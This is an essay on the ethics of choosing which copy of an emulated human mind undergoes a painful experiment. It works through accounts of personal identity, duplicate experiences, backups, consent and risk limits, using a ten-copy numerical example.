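# Choosing which copy of a digital mind bears the cost of an experiment

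## What copying a mind involves, and the choice it creates

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells, their connections and their states, and a computer would then reproduce how those parts interact. The resulting program is called an emulation. Unlike a brain, a program can be copied by anyone who holds the file, so researchers could run a kind of experiment that is impossible today. They could start many copies of one mind, harm one of them to learn something, and use what they learned to benefit the rest. Someone would have to choose which copy to harm.

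In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson explains how emulation could work even if nobody understood the brain as a whole. Researchers would identify small units, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, and learn how each unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it. They would then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole assembly on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the assembly should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the brain. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which requires a programmer to know the program's language but not why the program works.

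*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) showed how easily lifelike behaviour can mislead. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to the simulated body of a fruit fly and trained a separate network to translate between the two. The result was highly realistic fly walking, although the worm has no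 legs. The distinction matters ethically because an experiment on a good imitation of a person might hurt nobody.

No human emulation exists, and the most advanced animal work is on flies. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons built from the wiring map of one fly. Without training, the network steered a simulated body to 95% of the odour sources in the test arenas, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the wiring. Mouse and human work was still at the proof-of-concept stage when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within the next few years.

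An operator can save the state of a running emulation at any moment, as with any program. The saved state is a snapshot. Loading a snapshot and running it produces a copy, and the only technical limit on how many copies an operator can start is the supply of hardware. The person or emulation whose state the snapshot records is the original. Hanson expected people to want snapshots first as backups, to reload after an accident. Two copies from one snapshot are identical when they start, including their memories and intentions, and they diverge as their experiences differ. Copies that received exactly the same input might remain identical for a while. Telling one of them that it is the bearer, the copy that will undergo the experiment, would be enough to make it diverge from the others.

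Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological, in which case an emulation feels no pain and there is none to allocate among copies. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues against them by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished at a single replacement, one tiny part would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, the person would lose more and more of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness most plausibly survives even when no neurons remain. The argument assumes that a computational part can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does, and it doesn't explain how silicon could give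 rise to experience. Chalmers grants the second point but replies that nobody can explain how neurons do it either. If he is right, choosing which copy undergoes the experiment is a serious problem, and arguably it is serious even if there is only a fair chance that he is right.

### Why anyone would experiment on copies

Copies appeal to experimenters mainly because those made from one snapshot start out identical. In an ordinary drug trial, the people who take the drug differ from the people who take the placebo in their genes, habits and histories, so researchers need many subjects before they can be confident that the drug made the difference. With two copies, an experimenter could treat one, give the other the same surroundings without the treatment, and attribute any later difference between them to the treatment. If the treatment failed, the experimenter could load the snapshot again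 and try something else on a subject with no memory of the first attempt.

Hanson saw this in 1994, when he was asking how quickly economic pressure might change the values of emulated workers. He thought the change could go faster still if someone combined crude methods of altering a mind, the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, with the ability to "rerun experiments from identical starting points". He said he did not advocate this, but he expected that someone, somewhere, would do it if it worked. He also suspected that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary. In the same essay, he points out that torturing an upload (his word for an emulation) could leave no direct physical evidence, which matters when judging afterwards how an experimenter treated a copy.

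Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more systematic programme. An organisation could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, keep the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the others to free the hardware. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic alterations. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Harm to subjects is therefore the usual result of the method, whereas it would be a reason to stop a well-run medical trial. The programme is worth running only because the experimenter can delete the failures at little expense.

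Shulman adds that some of what the experimenter learned would be specific to the mind under test, which helps explain why the benefits might go to the subject's own copies. An adjustment that steadies one person's attention might do nothing for other people, or even harm them, but it should work on every other copy from the same snapshot, at least until those copies have drifted far apart. The copies who could serve as the subject would therefore also have the most to gain from the experiment.

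Other motives for emulating minds are kinder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to use emulations to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and at lower cost than trials in living patients allow. Their report deliberately sets ethical questions aside, but this hope raises one. An emulation of a depressed patient would be useful to a psychiatrist to the extent that it responded to treatment as the patient would, and that similarity is also the main reason to think it could suffer as the patient does.

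Shulman was interested in what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could easily find a volunteer. But emulations that care about their own futures in the ordinary way would, he says, prefer to escape, so choosing among them requires a procedure.

### What happens to the person who is copied

Suppose a woman called Mara has her brain scanned, and an operator starts several copies from the snapshot. Each copy remembers lying down in the scanner and would answer to her name. Saying that they are all Mara creates a logical problem. If the first and second copies are both Mara, then the first copy is the second copy, which cannot be right when one is in pain and the other is reading a book.

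Chalmers raises the same puzzle with a man called Dave, who uploads his mind but keeps his biological brain, so that both a BioDave and a DigiDave exist afterwards. Most people feel that BioDave keeps the house and the friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is a sort of offshoot. When all the copies are digital and start at the same time, none stands out as the original, so this instinct can't guide the choice. Philosophers have offered several accounts of such cases, three of which are directly relevant to choosing a bearer.

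Derek Parfit's answer, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that identity fails in such a case, and that this matters much less than we suppose. He imagined the two halves of a patient's brain being transplanted into two different bodies, each half keeping the patient's memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would say that the patient had survived, and it would be strange if the success of the other turned that survival into a death. Parfit concluded that the patient is identical to neither of the resulting people but has, in relation to both, everything that makes survival worth wanting. He called this relation R. It consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and overlapping chains of them, with the right kind of cause. On this account Mara is none of her copies, but her relation to each contains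 roughly what matters in her relation to the woman who will wake up in her bed tomorrow. The copies are not related to one another in the same way, since the fourth, for example, will never remember what happens to the seventh. Shulman distinguishes an emulation's "copy-descendants" from its "copy-siblings", and a person may care about her descendants as her own future without feeling the same about her siblings.

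David Lewis thought that one could have what matters in survival and keep identity too. "Survival and Identity" (1976) treats a person as a series of momentary stages joined by the right psychological links. Two persons can share some of these stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, when a person divides in two, there were two persons all along, and we counted them as one because nothing yet told them apart. If an operator starts ten copies of Mara, then at least ten persons lay down in the scanner, or eleven if the original also survives the scan. Each copy that says "I remember the scan" is right about its own past. Awkwardly, the number of persons scanned on Monday then depends on how many copies an operator starts on Friday. It is also unclear whom Mara speaks for when she says "I agree" before the scan, which matters for consent.

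On closest-continuer theories, at most one successor can be the original. Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). As Chalmers summarises it, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, subject to various constraints. If Mara's biological body lives on, the person with that body is Mara, and the copies are new people with her memories. If her body is gone and a single copy runs, that copy may well be Mara. If ten identical copies start at the same moment, they tie for closest, and on Nozick's version none of them is Mara. Critics object that this makes survival depend on outside facts, such as whether somebody has switched on a machine running another copy in another city. The theory also doesn't justify choosing a bearer from among the copies that are "not really" Mara, because a new person with Mara's nerves and memories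 would find the experiment exactly as painful as she would.

Philosophers disagree about all of this. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he would hesitate before trying the destructive kind. It would therefore be unwise to base the choice of which copy bears the burden on a single account. The accounts do agree that once the copies are running and their experiences differ, a pain that one feels is not felt by the others, and this makes the choice difficult. Philosophers still dispute whether exact duplicates of an experience add to the total harm.

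### Ten copies of Mara

A numerical example makes the procedures easier to compare. An operator starts ten copies from Mara's snapshot. One of them, the bearer, must undergo a painful test. The test lowers the bearer's wellbeing by 50 units, and what the researchers learn from it raises the wellbeing of all ten copies, including the bearer, by 8 units each. The bearer must keep running to receive its 8 units, so the example covers pain but not deletion. The totals exclude the original Mara, if she is still alive.

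The benefits total 80 units and the cost is 50, so the group gains 30, an average of 3 per copy. No copy ends up with 3, because nine finish at +8 and the bearer finishes at −42.

Much of the disagreement about this case is over when to judge it. Ex ante, before anyone knows who the bearer is, a copy with a one-in-ten chance of being chosen has an expected result of 0.1 × (−42) + 0.9 × 8, which is +3. A copy that cared only about its own prospects, and had no special dread of the worst outcome, would accept that gamble. Ex post, once the results are known, one copy is far worse off than if the test had never taken place, and its loss made the gains of the other nine possible.

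The total and average also depend on the number of copies. With *n* copies, the total is 8*n* − 50 and the average is 8 − 50/*n*. Six copies would together lose 2 units, seven would gain 6, and a hundred would gain 750, but the bearer stays at −42 in every case. An experimenter can therefore improve both figures by starting more copies, without helping the one that suffers.

The units are only for comparison. Nobody can measure wellbeing on a scale like this, and adding the figures together assumes that a gain to one copy can make up for a loss to another, which many moral philosophers deny. Using the same figures throughout keeps the facts fixed, so when two procedures lead to different verdicts, the reader can see that the difference comes from the procedures.

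If the ten were ordinary people, whoever made the choice would look for differences between them, such as better health, less to lose or a favour owed to the others. Ten fresh copies of Mara are equally brave, equally afraid of pain and equally deserving. They differ only in things like their serial numbers, the order in which they started and the machines they run on. Hanson asked a related question about which copies the law should punish for a crime that one of them had committed. He suggested that a society could hold all of them responsible and let them insure one another against fines. Mara's case differs from the criminal one because none of her copies has done anything to bring the test on itself.

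There are five broad ways to proceed. Designation uses a fixed rule, such as "the newest copy", to pick the bearer. Prior consent relies on an agreement that the original Mara gave before the copies existed. Volunteering relies on current consent, given by a copy that knows its own position and comes forward. A lottery picks the bearer at random, and it can be compulsory, with all ten copies in the draw whether or not they agreed, or open only to willing copies. Sharing divides the burden among the copies. If the pain could be split evenly, each copy would bear 5 units, receive 8 and finish at +3.

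Three tests help to judge between these. The test of consent is whether the copy that suffers agreed freely, knowing what it was agreeing to. Equality can be tested ex ante (did each copy have the same prospects?) or ex post (did each fare equally well?). A fair draw meets only the ex ante form, while an even split of the pain would meet both. The test of moral status is whether the procedure treats every copy as someone who matters for her own sake and can be wronged. An experimenter who says that losing one copy matters little, because nine more are running and the snapshot is safe, fails this test whichever copy is chosen.

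## How much harm is done to one copy, and when no copy may be asked

Some careful writers share the experimenter's feeling that one copy matters little while nine others are running. If so, the −42 in the example overstates the harm, and it hardly matters which copy bears it. But if these writers are wrong, some tests may be so harmful that nobody should ask any copy to undergo them, however fairly the copy is chosen.

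### Whether a duplicate counts for less

The computer engineer Wei Dai sets out the case for caring less in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation, with a hundred copies running on separate servers. The copies started with the same code and data and receive no random input, so they never diverge. The organisation that maintains the servers has nearly run out of money. It can shut down ninety-nine copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or it can stake its remaining money on a bet with a 1% chance of winning. If it wins, all hundred copies keep running, and if it loses, all of them stop.

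Wei Dai would keep the one copy rather than take a 1% chance of saving all hundred, and he guesses that most people would too. Somebody who values each copy separately and adds up the values should be indifferent, since one copy survives on average either way. But extra identical copies of himself seem to Dai to add little value, and losing them seems to matter little as long as one lives on. He calls this intuition "identical copy immortality".

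One reader of the post replied that ordinary caution explains the preference, since cautious people take a sure thing over a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another answered that people are cautious about money because their first hundred dollars do more for them than their last. Caution about copies would make sense only if extra copies mattered less, which is the point in dispute. A third reader raised a better reason for doubt, which is that human intuitions evolved in a world without copying. Wei Dai himself sees that the intuition could imply too much. If identical copies of us exist in other branches of a quantum universe, it could mean that our deaths in this one matter less, but few people take much comfort in that. He says he has no good idea how to solve the problem.

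Even if we fully accept the intuition, it applies only to copies that are still identical. It might excuse an operator who starts ten copies of Mara and stops nine while all ten are identical, since everything the nine had thought or felt would continue in the tenth. But it can't excuse hurting one of them, because that copy has diverged from the others by the time the pain begins, and no other copy contains what she is going through.

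An experimenter might also want to run the painful part more than once. Two machines could run the bearer in step to guard against hardware faults, or the operator could rerun it from the same saved state to check the result. If the runs are identical, it isn't obvious that the second one adds any pain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that they share a single experience, Unification. If Unification were true, making a second copy of a brain in agony would create no new pain, so the pain would be no reason against doing it. Torturing somebody might be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact match of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. Bostrom adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance processes will produce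 every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain, because all of it exists anyway. He thinks it much more reasonable to reject Unification.

He also asks when one mind becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wires runs an emulation. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half can run the whole emulation alone, and then carries the halves to different places. There was one stream of experience at the start and, if Duplication is true, there are two at the end. The insulation must have created the second stream, by enabling each half to respond differently if it received a different input. Carrying the halves apart can't have done so, because they were already working independently. Doubling single components whose outputs merge again creates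 no second experience, since one logic gate does far too little to support any. For Mara, this suggests that spare circuits inside one machine needn't multiply her pain, but a second complete machine running the bearer in step would double it.

Bostrom's ethical argument persuades only people who find the consequences of Unification absurd, and one of Wei Dai's readers was willing to say that torturing fifty identical minds is no worse than torturing one. But wrongly assuming that a second run adds no pain is worse than wrongly assuming that it does, because the first mistake leads an experimenter to torture somebody again, while the second only means giving up a check on the results.

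In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) considers benefit rather than harm, and asks what it is worth to repeat a good life. Alice is 21 and, like a number of other people, is dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Technicians can scan her and run the rest of her life N times as an emulation, or scan N different people and run each life once. The emulations are isolated, exactly repeatable and unobserved, and all the lives would be equally good. If each life has a value V, both plans are worth NV, and running Alice N times is probably cheaper. Kent finds it hard to shake off the feeling that it is also worse. He calls the moderate view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running different lives "replication inferiority", and the more extreme view that repeating it adds nothing "replication futility". He can see no reason why it should matter whether the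 lives run side by side or one after another.

Kent then lets small errors into the emulations, so that a colour briefly looks a shade different in one of them. It would be strange if so small a difference restored the full value of a life, so anyone who discounts exact copies should discount near copies too. This could mean discounting the harm to Mara's bearer, who is nearly the same as her siblings. But Kent's argument depends on the differences having no important effect on experience, and severe pain is an important effect. He is also asking about creating good lives. A universe with a billion Alices is disappointing partly because it lacks variety, but variety would not make agony any better. Kent writes that he has no fully satisfactory answer and knows of nobody who claims to have one. He also warns that people could use measures of similarity between lives to dehumanise groups they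 dislike.

### Death, lost memories and pain

An experimenter can harm a copy by ending her life, removing some of her memories or making her suffer. Other copies can make up for much of the harm of ending her life, but for none of her suffering.

Suppose the test kills the fourth copy of Mara a day after she started. Most of what an ordinary death destroys survives in the other nine copies. Her parents still have a daughter who remembers her childhood, and the other copies know how her half-finished novel ends. The test destroys one day of experience and the future that the fourth copy expected to have. If she cares about her own future in the ordinary way, the other copies' futures are a poor substitute, since none of them will remember her day or carry out what she decided during it. The loss also grows with time, because after a year apart she may have friends, opinions and work that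 no other copy shares, and her death would then be much more like an ordinary one.

A backup can reduce the loss when a copy is destroyed. Anders Sandberg discussed the moral problems of emulation in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) and in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He said death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends a person's experience and identity for good. Emulations could have what he calls "partial deaths", which seem less bad. An emulation might risk its life and be destroyed, and an operator could then restore it from a backup, without whatever it had learned since the backup was made.

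How partial the bearer's death is depends on when her backup was made. If the operator saves her state just before the test, restoring it loses only the test. If the only backup is the snapshot from which all ten copies started, restoring it produces another fresh sibling, which gives her nothing the other nine hadn't already. An operator who promises to bring her back should be able to tell her which state will be loaded and when it was saved.

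Siblings and backups, however, do not reduce the bearer's pain while it lasts. The other nine copies can finish her novel, but they can't take on any of her pain. Sandberg considers a human emulation's suffering as bad as a human's, and he would give emulations the benefit of the doubt about whether they feel.

Erasing the bearer's memory of the test can prevent only later harm. Suppose 40 of the 50 units in the example are pain during the test and 10 are nightmares afterward. A perfect erasure prevents the nightmares but not the pain she has already felt, so she finishes at −32 instead of −42.

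An experimenter has to choose which copy will bear a painful test before the copy has felt any pain, so a plan to erase the memory afterwards is little reason to discount the pain. Erased pain may seem hardly to matter once the test is over, even to the copy that bore it, and a case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* helps to explain why. Surgeons at an imaginary hospital operate without anaesthetic and then make their patients forget the operation. A patient wakes up and can't tell whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation today. Parfit says that he would be greatly relieved to learn that the ten hours were behind him. We mind pain much more when it is still to come. A patient still waiting for such surgery would get little comfort from hearing that he will forget it.

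Complete memory erasure can also be the same operation as deleting the bearer and restoring a backup. If the operator overwrites her current state with the one saved before the test, the machine ends up holding exactly what it would hold after a deletion and a restart. The resulting software is the same in both cases, even if the operator thinks of erasure as a treatment and deletion as a killing. So either wiping a long stretch of memory is a partial death, or deleting and restoring a copy takes no more from her than forgetting does.

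Restoring a backup makes the harm easy to overlook. After the restart ten copies are running, each has gained 8 units, and none remembers being hurt. The true total is +40, not the +80 found by adding up the running copies' gains, because the bearer's 40 units of pain still count. Whether the bearer herself receives 8 of those units depends on whether the restored copy is her, which the accounts of identity don't settle. The restart also removes the best witness to what the experimenter did. Hanson's warning that torturing an upload could leave no direct physical evidence applies especially here, so anyone who plans to erase a test should first put a full record of it beyond the experimenter's reach.

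Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment, knowing that an operator will delete the suffering copy and load a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out on the ground that some things are never acceptable for science, but he points out that ideas about unacceptable suffering and risk have changed before. A recent backup removes much of the objection to killing the copy, but it doesn't make the pain any more acceptable. A painless test that is sure to kill a freshly saved copy may therefore be easier to defend than a survivable test that hurts terribly, whereas doctors would roughly reverse that ranking for a human volunteer.

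A test can also leave the copy alive but damaged. Sandberg thinks we would have a duty to look after emulations with brain damage from flawed early scans, and that ethics might forbid researchers to switch them off. The duty seems no weaker when an experimenter has caused the damage on purpose. If switching off damaged emulations is wrong, nobody could ethically run the programme that Shulman described, which depends on routinely deleting the failures.

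### Whether the gains can make up for the loss

People often accept pain for a later benefit. Someone who has a tooth pulled on Monday so they can eat comfortably on Friday both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. If the ten copies are in some sense all Mara, an experimenter could likewise say that Mara suffers 50 units of harm and receives 80 units of benefit.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to similar reasoning about ordinary societies. One person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one such person, merging everybody's gains and losses into a single balance, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. He had in mind separate human beings with their own plans of life, whereas copies of Mara start out with the same plan. His objection still applies to them. A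 visit to the dentist is reasonable because the person who has the pain also gets the benefit, but here 72 of the 80 units go to nine copies who never had the pain.

Only Mara, before the scan, could plausibly see the test as a trade within one life. On Parfit's account, she can anticipate ten futures, nine slightly better than they would have been and one dreadful. But nobody in any of those futures can look back on both the pain and the whole benefit and decide that the test was worth it.

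Parfit replied to Rawls that if identity over time is only a matter of psychological connections, which can be strong or weak, then the boundaries between lives are less deep than most of us believe, and this might change our principles of fair distribution. The principles might apply more widely. We usually think it unfair to burden a child for his brother's benefit but not for his own benefit as an adult. If the child is only weakly connected to the adult he will become, the two cases start to look alike, and principles of fairness should apply within a single life as well as between lives. The principles might also carry less weight. If the separateness of persons is less important than we supposed, it matters less who bears a burden and more how large the total benefit is. Parfit thought such changes were defensible but not forced on us.

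Parfit's reply is of limited help to the experimenter. Once the copies diverge, they share only a past, and nothing new passes between their minds. A principle broad enough to protect a child from being burdened for the benefit of his later self would surely protect one copy from being burdened for the benefit of another. Any reduction in the principle's weight would apply to everybody, so an experimenter who cites Parfit as a reason to burden a copy should be equally ready to burden a stranger for the same total gain.

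In the example, the bearer ends 42 units down and the others together end 72 units up, so the test comes out ahead unless fairness makes each unit of her loss count for more than about 1.7 units of their gain. With a hundred copies, the others gain 792 units, and each unit of her loss would have to count for almost nineteen units of their gain. By starting more copies, an operator can outweigh whatever extra weight we give to the person who does worst.

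Some moral philosophers avoid this by refusing to add up the gains. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon considers the objections each person could make on her own behalf and compares them one at a time. The bearer can object that the test leaves her 42 units worse off. If the experimenter cancels the test, no other copy can object to missing out on more than 8 units. The bearer's objection is stronger, even if there are a thousand other copies, unless her agreement or a fair chance of avoiding the test changes the comparison.

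Copies can have complaints of this kind only once they have diverged. While all ten have the same experiences, none is worse off than another. Once one is in pain and the others aren't, she can complain that nine people are better off than she is and have done nothing to deserve it. Their likeness makes her complaint stronger, if anything, because nobody can tell her that she was better suited to the test. She may find it hard to resent the others, since she would have accepted the benefit in their place, but her loss is just as large.

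### How much harm is too much

Even people who believe that gains to many can outweigh a loss to one may think that some losses are too great to ask of anyone. Doctors and lawyers have argued about such a limit since 1947, when American judges at the trial of Nazi doctors listed ten conditions for experiments on human beings. Under the fifth point of this Nuremberg Code, researchers may not run an experiment if they have reason to believe that it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". The sixth point requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment is meant to solve.

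A researcher could scan her own brain, run the test on the copy and invoke the exception by saying that she was experimenting on herself. *Self-censorship* reports that the bioethicist George Annas traces the exception to the needs of the prosecution at Nuremberg, which wanted a case that nobody could turn against the United States for military experiments that had knowingly risked subjects' lives. Annas himself rejects the exception. *The Nuremberg Code–A critique* objects that an investigator's readiness to risk his own life gives him no right to endanger anyone else's, and compares him to a drunken pilot who risks his own life along with his passengers'. A researcher who runs the test on her copy doesn't even share the risk, because only the copy will feel the experiment, even though it will remember designing it.

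The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), the best-known international statement of medical research ethics, sets no fixed limit on risk for adults who consent. Under the October 2024 version, researchers may proceed only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to the participants. They must minimize those risks, monitor them throughout, and reconsider the study if the risks prove to outweigh the potential benefits. They may never put the search for knowledge ahead of the rights and interests of an individual participant. If people can't consent and the research is unlikely to benefit them, researchers may expose them only to minimal risk and burden.

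A rule that harm must be proportionate to benefit protects copies less well than patients, because the operator can increase the total benefit by starting more copies. An operator can also get round a limit on the probability of harm by choosing the copy at random. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* reports no consensus on a limit on risk for healthy volunteers, but the suggestions it lists include a 1% risk of death and the risks people take when they donate an organ. Suppose an operator randomly picks one of a hundred copies for a test that is certain to kill. Each copy faces a 1% risk of death before the draw, so the study appears to comply with a 1% limit, even though the chosen copy will certainly die. The limit protects that copy only if reviewers apply it to the risk the copy faces after the draw.

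Ethicists still dispute whether a well-informed adult can consent to any level of risk. Shaw (2014), in *The right to participate in high-risk research*, argues that review boards should never reject a study as too dangerous, and should only make sure that volunteers understand the risks and potential benefits. Eyal (2020), in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?*, also rejects any upper limit on risk that applies however valuable the study is. Robert Steel, quoted in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, would accept even very unfavourable risks if the study's goals and its way of selecting subjects are sensitive enough to the participants' own values.

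In 2009, Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe argued against fixing a limit in advance, but they saw reason for caution because nobody can be sure what a particular study will contribute. This caution applies to Mara's case, where the pain is certain but the benefit is only predicted. If the test has less than a 62.5% chance of producing its 80 units of benefit, and otherwise produces nothing, the expected total is negative.

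On the other side, *On the Alleged Right to Participate in High‐Risk Research* calls Shaw's proposed right ill-founded. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, try to explain why consent should have limits. They imagine a study that exposes each of ten competent adults to a 50% risk of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough patients stood to benefit, the expected benefits might outweigh the expected deaths, yet the study would be wrong even if all ten agreed. Consent, they say, is a power to make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, and people are better off if that power is limited, because they make mistakes and would seldom gain from being able to authorise catastrophic harm to themselves. Segal and Wendler reach a similar limit by appealing to respect, since someone who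 tortures a person at her own request still fails to treat her interests as worth protecting.

Segal and Wendler argue that volunteers may take more than trivial risks. Since we let people donate kidneys to help others, they say, we should let healthy adults consent to a kidney biopsy for research. A biopsy kills between 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 1,000 patients, and donating a kidney kills roughly 3 to 6 in 10,000 donors.

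Their reasoning leads to different limits for a copy's death and for her pain. If an operator saved the bearer's state a few minutes before her death, she loses only a few minutes by mistakenly agreeing to die, and being able to accept lethal tests might be quite useful to her. Backups don't make it any wiser to let her agree to torture. A ceiling for copies should therefore mainly limit how bad the pain is and how long it lasts. Reviewers should measure its length in the bearer's own time, because a fast enough computer could put her through a week of pain in an afternoon.

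No theory sets an exact limit on the harm. Segal and Wendler concede that theory can't even settle whether the acceptable risk of death is 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 10,000, and they leave that to the judgement of reasonable people. A sensible starting point for copies is the worst pain that a review committee would let an informed human volunteer go through. Anyone who wants to allow more needs a reason, and the existence of nine other copies doesn't provide one, because it doesn't reduce the pain.

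### Questions to settle before selection

Choosing the copy fairly doesn't justify an experiment that nobody should run. Before asking for volunteers or drawing lots, the person in charge should be able to answer the following questions.

- Does the test need a subject who can feel pain? Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers for emulated animals, or simulations with the pain systems left out, and an experimenter should try both before hurting Mara. The fourth point of the Nuremberg Code already requires researchers to avoid unnecessary suffering.
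- How many times will somebody go through it? The count should include every rerun and every extra machine running in step.
- What happens to the bearer afterwards? She needs to know the date of her backup, whether anyone intends to delete her or erase the test, and who will look after her if it leaves her damaged.
- Is the test worth running for the copies that already exist? Copies that the operator starts only to raise the total shouldn't count.
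- Would a review committee let an informed human volunteer suffer the same pain for the same length of time? If it would not, the experimenter should ask none of the ten, and should turn down any copy who offers.

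## Consent given before the copies exist

Mara could try to settle the matter before the scan by signing a form agreeing to the test. The experimenter could then start the copies, pick one, and remind her that she remembers signing. This seems the least high-handed way to choose which copy suffers, because the decision comes from the person whose life all the copies remember. But the copy in pain has had no say since she woke up, and the consent came from someone who was not in pain and may never be.

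### Two agreements

Suppose Mara is already running as an emulation, so she could take the test herself, and an operator offers to make one copy of her. She might sign a form that reads "the new copy will bear it, not I", or one that reads "one of us will bear it, and I do not know which". The outcome is much the same either way. Two women with Mara's memories each gain 8 units from the research, and one of them loses 50 to the test, so one finishes at +8 and the other at −42.

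Mara has every reason to sign the "not I" form, which gives her 8 units for certain, and to refuse the "one of us" form, which gives her an even chance of +8 or −42, an average of −17. The experiment causes the two of them a combined loss of 34 units, but only the "one of us" form gives her a selfish reason to care about that, because it puts her own future at risk. If there were ten of them, including Mara, the "one of us" form would be worth +3 to her on average and she might sensibly sign it. The "not I" form would still be worth +8 to her, however badly the test hurt the copy.

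A "not I" signature is therefore permission to hurt somebody else. A woman's own benefit doesn't entitle her to consent to a painful operation on her sister. Mara might answer that because the copy has her memories and character, it is much closer to her than a sister. *The Just Soul* (2014) argues that two beings can share physical, psychological and narrative continuity and still be in what philosophers call the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make justice between them both possible and necessary. Beings in these circumstances owe each other duties of justice. Mara and her copy seem to be in them, since one can gain at the other's expense and both can understand a fair arrangement.

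The wording of the form doesn't always show which agreement Mara has made. If she is a biological woman who will walk out of the clinic after the scan, and the experimenter will choose only among the ten copies, she can sign "one of us" while privately expecting to be at home when the test begins. Paul Durham, a character in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), is in this state of mind when he has himself scanned so that he can experiment on the copy. He tries hard to prepare for life inside a computer, but the copy later realises that much of his courage came from knowing that another version of him would stay outside, in no danger. An experimenter could check whether Mara is relying on the same thought by asking if she would still sign if the scan were going to destroy her body and only the ten copies would live on.

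### Whom the signature binds

Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need updating for cases where someone copies one of the parties, and asked whether the contract would then apply to both. The three accounts of identity lead to different answers for Mara's form.

Lewis's account is the most helpful to the experimenter. If ten copies start, at least ten persons shared a body in the scanner, and all of them signed. With the "one of us" form, each agreed to a one-in-ten risk and one of them was unlucky. The "not I" form is less helpful. If Mara keeps running and the operator starts a single copy, two persons said together "the new copy will bear it, not I", and for one of them it was false. Lewis admitted that predictions made before a division can be ambiguous in this way. The bearer agreed to somebody else's pain, so the experimenter can't treat her signature as agreement to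 her own. Even with the "one of us" form, none of the ten persons could refuse alone, because they shared the hand that signed.

On Parfit's account, no copy is Mara, but each starts with strong psychological connections to her, and the force of her consent may fade as those connections do. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) examines Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can allow him to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her to, because a man without his ideals would no longer be him. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him revoke the document. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. Parfit approves of her refusal.

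A copy that woke up ten minutes ago is about as closely connected to Mara as Mara would have been to herself the next morning. A copy that has lived for twenty years since the scan is much less closely connected to her, and on Parfit's view Mara's old promise might bind that copy only weakly or not at all. On fast hardware, a copy could live those twenty years within a week, so any prior consent should expire after a set amount of time as the copy experiences it.

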